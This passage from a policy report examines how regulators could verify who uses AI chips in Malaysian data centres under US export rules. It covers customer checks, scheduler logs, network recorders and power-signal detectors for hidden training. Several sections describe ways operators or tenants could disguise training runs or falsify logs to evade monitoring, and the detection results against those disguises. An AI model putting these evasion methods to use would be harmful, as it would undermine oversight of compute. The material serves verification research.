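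The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

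Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed. Congress has not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The March text would have a limited effect on existing data centres because it gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and applied to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed with the same operator would not clearly be covered. BIS considers that a change of use can be a transfer, so the requirement might cover some installed chips, but probably not those whose use stays the same.

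The text also described audits as "periodic". Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require surprise visits. The objection is sound, because an operator that knows the date of an audit can borrow servers from another site and return them the next day.

### Power, customs and satellite evidence

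Electricity use can reveal undeclared chips even if inspectors can't enter the site. The 4,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur should need a little under 6 megawatts, including cooling. If the site regularly draws 12 megawatts, something else is running there. Low consumption is harder to interpret, because the declared chips may be idle, still in their boxes or gone.

Power readings are too imprecise to replace a count of the chips. Removing 400 chips from a site with 20,000 would reduce power demand by about 2%, and a week of lower use could easily do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, that neither necessarily uses its full rating, and that servers contain many other components. An operator could replace 1,000 H100s with 700 B200s and keep the chips' total rated power the same,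 while raising their total TPP from 15.8 million to 25.2 million.

Satellite images can show the size of a building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation. They can help find undeclared sites or show that a supposed data centre is an empty shell. They can't show which chips are inside, or distinguish an AI cluster from an ordinary data centre of similar size.

Customs records show chips moving between countries if the sender described the goods truthfully. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. An estimated $1 billion worth of chips reached China in three months of 2025, so either most smuggled chips travel under other descriptions or C4ADS saw only a small part of the trade. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing customs filings with carriers' tracking data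 and warehouse receipts, but they rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because sophisticated smugglers can forge the papers.

### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plan

Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement covers AI chips only when they leave or pass through the country. Importers need no licence, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* noted that Chinese data centres could still import US chips for use in Malaysia.

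As a result, the Malaysian government has permit applications for chips that are exported openly but no reliable list of imported chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for the buyers' names. BIS should be better able to identify buyers for deliveries since 19 November, which have needed a licence or a monthly report.

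Malaysian officials are also asking customs whether anyone has re-exported chips. Johari told reporters that he had not yet seen documents proving any re-exports, and that investigators would need the shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Smugglers who exported chips without a permit are unlikely to have filed accurate manifests.

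On 12 November Johari described a plan to make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government would monitor each site throughout its life, not only at approval. Operators would also have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. This charge is meant to stop companies from hoarding power, but it would also make it more expensive to rent a large site as cover for chips that have gone elsewhere.

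The plan could give Malaysia its first baseline, but the Digital Ministry does not expect to bring its data-centre bill to Parliament until 2027. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only chips under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This would weaken the power check. If a site declared 4,000 H100s but drew 12 megawatts, the operator could attribute the extra power to other chips it did not have to report, and an official would have to visit to check.

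## Checking who uses a cluster and for what

An inspector can confirm that all the declared chips are in their racks without learning who uses them, because an operator can switch tenants in minutes without visibly changing the chips. Evidence about use has to come from contracts, computer records and measurements taken while the chips are running, and the operator controls most of this evidence.

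### What the operator would have to prove

"This cluster serves only permitted parties" is too vague to check. For a site with 20,000 H100s, a statement that someone could test might read:

Only the operator and the five customers named below used the chips on the attached list between 1 January and 31 March 2027. No customer had more chips at any time than the number beside its name. Companies from restricted countries, renting directly or through others, never had more than 757 H100s in total. No customer used the chips for military or weapons work, or to train a model for a company not named below.

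Any one of these sentences can be false while the others are true. All five customers might be genuine while one of them uses twice its share. The dates matter because an auditor who visits on 1 February learns nothing about a tenant that rents 5,000 chips for a week in March. "At any time" matters because the 12 million TPP limit applies to speed, so an average over the quarter could hide a large, short rental.

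It is hardest to prove whom a customer is working for. Two customers could run identical training jobs on identical chips, one for itself and the other for a client in Shenzhen.

### Customer checks under the remote-access rule

BIS made suppliers responsible for checking who uses a cluster and for what. According to National Law Review, a supplier that wants to show it had no knowledge of a prohibited use must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

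This works well against an operator that wants more chips. An operator with no orders pending has no supplier asking questions.

Suppose a shell for a Shenzhen company, registered in Singapore last year with one director, asks to rent 700 B300s (37.8 million TPP). BIS has published warning signs for chip sellers that an operator could also apply to tenants, such as having almost no online presence or not disclosing where the ultimate parent is. Avellar and Grunewald would also have companies collect the names of owners, their shareholdings and the top executives in high-risk cases, and run them through commercial databases. These checks would catch a careless shell but might miss a careful one, because the databases can be incomplete.

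The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, written for cloud services, defined a beneficial owner as someone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it. Five owners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, so the operator would have to find out who makes the decisions. It should also ask who is paying, because shareholder checks on Megaspeed found no Chinese owners even though Alibaba's deposits roughly equalled the price of the hardware.

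A reseller can honestly pass every ownership check even when its customers are the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need about their customers' customers. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale and restricted-country use and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. An operator could instead allow resale to named companies and require the reseller to ask before adding another. If the reseller refuses to name anyone, the operator cannot answer its own supplier's questions, and the presumption of knowledge would probably apply to the supplier's next shipment.

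Operators have to check who owns and controls a customer, but the answer may not tell them whether they need a licence. For example, a Shenzhen group might sell 70% of its Singapore AI subsidiary to the managers, keep 30% and remain the main client. National Law Review reports that BIS included ownership and control in the checks to stop companies avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", but describes the licence requirement as depending on headquarters alone. On that reading, the operator would find the 30% stake and still not know whether it needed a licence. Jones Day describes the requirement as also covering companies that Chinese persons own or control, which could include the spin-off if the group still directs it.

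Computing power that the spin-off uses to train models for its former parent counts towards the limit, but ownership records cannot show whether the spin-off is doing this.

### Billing and scheduling records

Researchers proposed using cloud companies' records for oversight before BIS regulated cloud rental. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that cloud companies identify large customers much as banks identify account holders. The same year, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity so that inspectors could later look for large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposed that cloud companies act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers".

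Billing and scheduling records are the easiest place to start. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs which customer's job ran where and when. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers already collect chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for commercial reasons.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud company calculates the operations each customer performed, adds them up and compares the total with the hours it billed. The company would report twice a year. They rate the method as moderately effective and note that export-control officials do not yet use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related idea, that a data centre should account for enough of its chips' work that the unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a violation.

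To check compliance with the November rule, an auditor needs to know how many chips are unexplained in each hour, because a large but brief violation can use a small share of the total hours. In a 90-day quarter, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million GPU-hours. A hidden tenant using 758 H100s, just above the limit, for the whole quarter would use 1.64 million of them, or 3.8%. An operator that explained 97% of its hours would therefore rule out a violation lasting the whole quarter, but not a shorter one. A tenant with 7,580 chips, ten times the limit, would use the same 1.64 million GPU-hours in nine days.

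The operator writes both the log and the invoices, so it could record a secret tenant's jobs as its own research. An auditor could ask some of the named customers how many chips they were renting on a given date, as financial auditors ask a company's debtors to confirm what they owe. A customer that never rented the chips would have no reason to confirm the entry unless it was helping the operator.

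Operators could also send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor could then detect later edits, but a log that was false from the start would still match its fingerprint.

A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that a verifier rerun a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that all parties trust. This could expose an operator that declared a weather simulation but trained a language model. The verifier would need the customer's program and data, which many customers would refuse to hand over.

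### Access logs and network traffic

Access logs list the accounts that connected to the machines, with times and network addresses. Cloud companies routinely keep these logs, but they are easy to misread. An engineer in Shenzhen can connect through a rented computer in Singapore, and the log will show a Singapore address. A US company's employee on a business trip may connect from Shanghai. The legal test depends on where the employee's company is headquartered, so a log without Chinese addresses proves very little, though a Chinese address is a reason to ask questions. The operator can also delete entries.

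A recorder on the cable between the data centre and the outside world would be harder to bypass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device, which would tap the connection and preserve evidence of the traffic that both the operator and the verifier could trust. With a complete record, the operator could not quietly leave a customer's jobs out of the log. The design is still schematic and does not deal with undeclared hardware, so a second cable that the verifier did not know about would defeat it.

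Network traffic inside the site can also help show what a cluster is being used for, because chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. The same paper cites earlier work on using outside network equipment to limit bandwidth by type of work. Limiting bandwidth between groups of servers could slow large training runs without anyone reading the data, but it would also slow lawful runs.

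### Signed reports from chips

The secret key that lets a chip prove its identity in a location check could also sign a report of what the chip has been doing. A regulator that trusted the manufacturer could then tell that nobody had altered the report after the chip signed it. Producing such a report is much harder than proving the chip's identity.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, list what monitoring would need to guard against a dishonest operator. The monitoring program would need readings that the operator could not falsify, and it would have to sign them so that nobody could replace them with an old recording of permitted work. The chip would also have to prove that it was running the genuine program, since an operator might install one that labelled every job as harmless.

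Even a perfect report would identify a chip and perhaps its software, but not the person paying for the job. If a Singapore start-up trains a model for a Shenzhen bank, the report can accurately show that the start-up's program ran without revealing the bank's involvement. Signed reports are most useful for supporting the scheduler's log, because they make it hard to claim that a busy chip was idle.

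### Telling training from other work

Section 744.24 counts training and running models equally, so an operator can apply the 12 million TPP limit without distinguishing them. The operator does need to distinguish them if a licence allows a tenant to run models but not train them, or if a customer has promised not to train models for others.

Training leaves physical traces. To answer a question, a model only has to calculate forwards, from input to output. During training, the chips also calculate backwards to work out how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training takes about three times as much computation as the forward calculation alone for the same amount of text.

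Researchers tested whether a program could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, it classified 98.2% of samples correctly. The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. In the last round, the evader could examine the detector's internal workings. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that most of each sample contained something else. After further improvement, the detector still caught only 43–87% of previously unseen disguises of this last kind. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the detector caught it at least 99.6% of the time.

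A tenant normally cannot alter these readings, so an honest operator could use the method now to catch a tenant that had promised not to train. BIS could not use it in the same way against a dishonest operator, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings.

A verifier can avoid that software by measuring the electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work. Their program distinguished training, running models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Weight updates were especially recognisable because power briefly drops when they happen. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective one mixed ordinary questions with training that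 changed only a small part of the model, and it reduced detection to 48–88%. A rule that checked for the drop in power raised detection to at least 98%.

Both methods need examples of training, and training disguised in a new way may not resemble them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the operator's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary model use, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

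The monitor's weak point is the reference recording. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm level, the monitor could no longer detect one form of hidden training. It still detected undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs while they make the reference recording.

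*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a cheaper measurement, taken at the site's main power supply. Large training jobs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in step. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a whole day. In small experiments, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93–267% more computing power.

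However, the simulated training job used 90% of the site's AI power. A hidden tenant with 800 of 20,000 chips would use only about 4%, and other tenants might be training lawfully at the same time. At a shared site, meters on individual racks or tenants' sections should therefore be more useful than a single meter for the whole site.

These experiments tested ways to distinguish training from other work, but not a shopping recommender from a chatbot, so they offer little help with the exception for recommender systems. Power readings also cannot identify the customer.

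### Chips that need renewed permission

Under offline licensing, a chip would run for a set time or amount of work and then stop until its owner loaded a new permission. The owner could do this without connecting the chip to the internet. James Petrie has proposed the idea for export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites a version that works through firmware, the low-level software inside the chip.

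Renewal would give a regulator a regular occasion to ask who is using installed chips, which BIS now lacks. The regulator could refuse permission until an operator produced its tenant records, but granting permission would not show that the records were true.

Everyone would have to trust whoever issued the permissions, since a mistake or a political dispute could stop a hospital's chips as easily as a smuggler's. The method is still a design and would be hard to introduce on chips already in use. A cooperative owner might install new firmware, but an owner with something to hide would have good reason to refuse, and with physical access to the chips it might also find a way around the lock.

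### One regime for a 20,000-chip site

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor opened in 2025 with 2,000 H100s and rented 1,200 of them to a Shenzhen-owned software firm. On BIS's reading of the 2023 test, the supplier may have needed a licence because the firm rented 60% of the site's capacity, so the operator relies on the May 2026 exemption for those chips. By November 2026, the operator had added 18,000 more chips for other customers, and the software firm had cut its rental to 700.

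| Who has the chips | H100s | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company's subsidiary | 6,000 | Which clients it serves |
| European drug maker | 4,000 | Whether it does work for anyone else |
| Singapore reseller | 4,000 | Who its customers are |
| Malaysian bank | 3,000 | Whether it lets others use spare capacity |
| Shenzhen-owned software firm | 700 | Whether it also rents through someone else |
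| The operator itself | 1,300 | Whether the work is really its own |
| Nobody (idle or spare) | 1,000 | Whether the chips are really idle |

The regime would start with a list of the serial numbers of all 20,000 chips, marking the 2,000 that rely on the exemption. Replacements for those 2,000 would not inherit the exemption. The operator would keep a file on each customer's ownership, funding and intended use, and update it whenever any of these changed. The reseller would have to report who its customers were and how many chips each one had.

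The operator would send an auditor a fingerprint of the scheduler's log every day. At the end of the quarter, the auditor would pick chip-hours at random and ask the named customers to confirm them. If 758 chips had served a secret tenant throughout the quarter, 78 random picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. If the rental had lasted only nine days, the auditor would need about 790 picks for the same chance.

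An operator could most easily hide a tenant in the entries for its own work or for idle chips, because nobody outside the company could confirm them. Those entries cover 2,300 chips, three times the limit. A meter on the idle racks would quickly show whether 758 of the supposedly idle chips were working, since at full power those chips alone would draw about half a megawatt. The auditor could insist on rerunning a sample of the operator's own jobs, because no customer's secrets would be at stake.

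This combination should catch an operator that rents out chips without recording it, a known tenant that takes more than its share, and a company that Chinese investors have openly bought. Power sensors could be reserved for customers bound by specific commitments, such as a tenant whose licence bars it from training.

The reseller could still get around the regime. If the operator has to add all its restricted-country customers together, the software firm's 700 chips leave room for only 57 more. The reseller could take the site over the limit by secretly passing 58 H100s, less than 1.5% of what it rents, to customers in restricted countries. The auditor could check the customers the reseller names, but would catch a lie only if the reseller made a mistake or someone talked. The regime would also miss a genuine drug maker that trained a model for a Chinese partner and sent it the weights.

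Tenants could also escape notice by splitting their work between operators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. This might reveal, for example, that the same group was renting 700 chips at each of ten sites. Competitors would have to agree to share information about their customers, and the companies most involved in evasion would have the least reason to join.

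BIS could not impose this regime under the May exemption, which places no conditions on operators. But since November the Johor operator's suppliers have needed licences for new restricted chips, and BIS could make regular audits a condition of those licences. If the operator planned no more purchases, BIS could threaten to withdraw the exemption, but withdrawal would affect only the 2,000 older chips and would be hard to enforce in Malaysia.

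### Confidentiality, cost and the host country

Records of a drug maker's chip-hours could reveal when it started a large project. Even if it has done nothing wrong, the company might reasonably object to sending them to a US agency, especially if a competitor could later obtain them.

Power measurements may also expose customers' secrets. Rahman and Tajdari present their readings as a way to protect privacy, because they do not include a customer's data or model. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals of this general kind to recover details of AI models and even users' text. Their detector worked almost as well after they reduced the detail of their recordings 256-fold, so a regulator could collect much less detail than their equipment allows. They did not test whether the reduced recordings would still reveal secrets.

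The simplest protection is to keep raw records with an independent auditor, who reports only what the regulator needs to know. For example, the auditor could confirm that every customer stayed within its allocation, or identify any that did not. BIS would have to trust the auditor, but could check its work by occasionally sending someone else to repeat the audit.

Most of the records already exist, so a basic regime would mainly require staff time. But with a sensor on each of the 20,000 chips, the site would have about 2,300 false alarms an hour at the rate in Kimpson's experiment. Placing sensors on 150 randomly chosen chips would cut this to about 17 an hour, and a hidden job on 758 chips would almost certainly use at least one chip with a sensor. However, the operator would know where the sensors were and could run the job on other chips, unless the auditor moved the sensors or mixed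 them with dummies.

An audit in Johor also needs Malaysia's consent, or at least its tolerance. The Malaysian government may not want a foreign agency to collect records about a Malaysian bank, and could forbid the operator from handing them over.

Malaysia could appoint the auditors itself and share only the results. It has a reason to do so, because BIS will consider a country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS when it reviews licences for the five newly restricted countries, according to National Law Review (2026). A government that produced reliable audits might get chips for its data centres more easily. If the government protected a favoured operator, BIS might not find out unless it could send its own inspector to repeat some of the checks.
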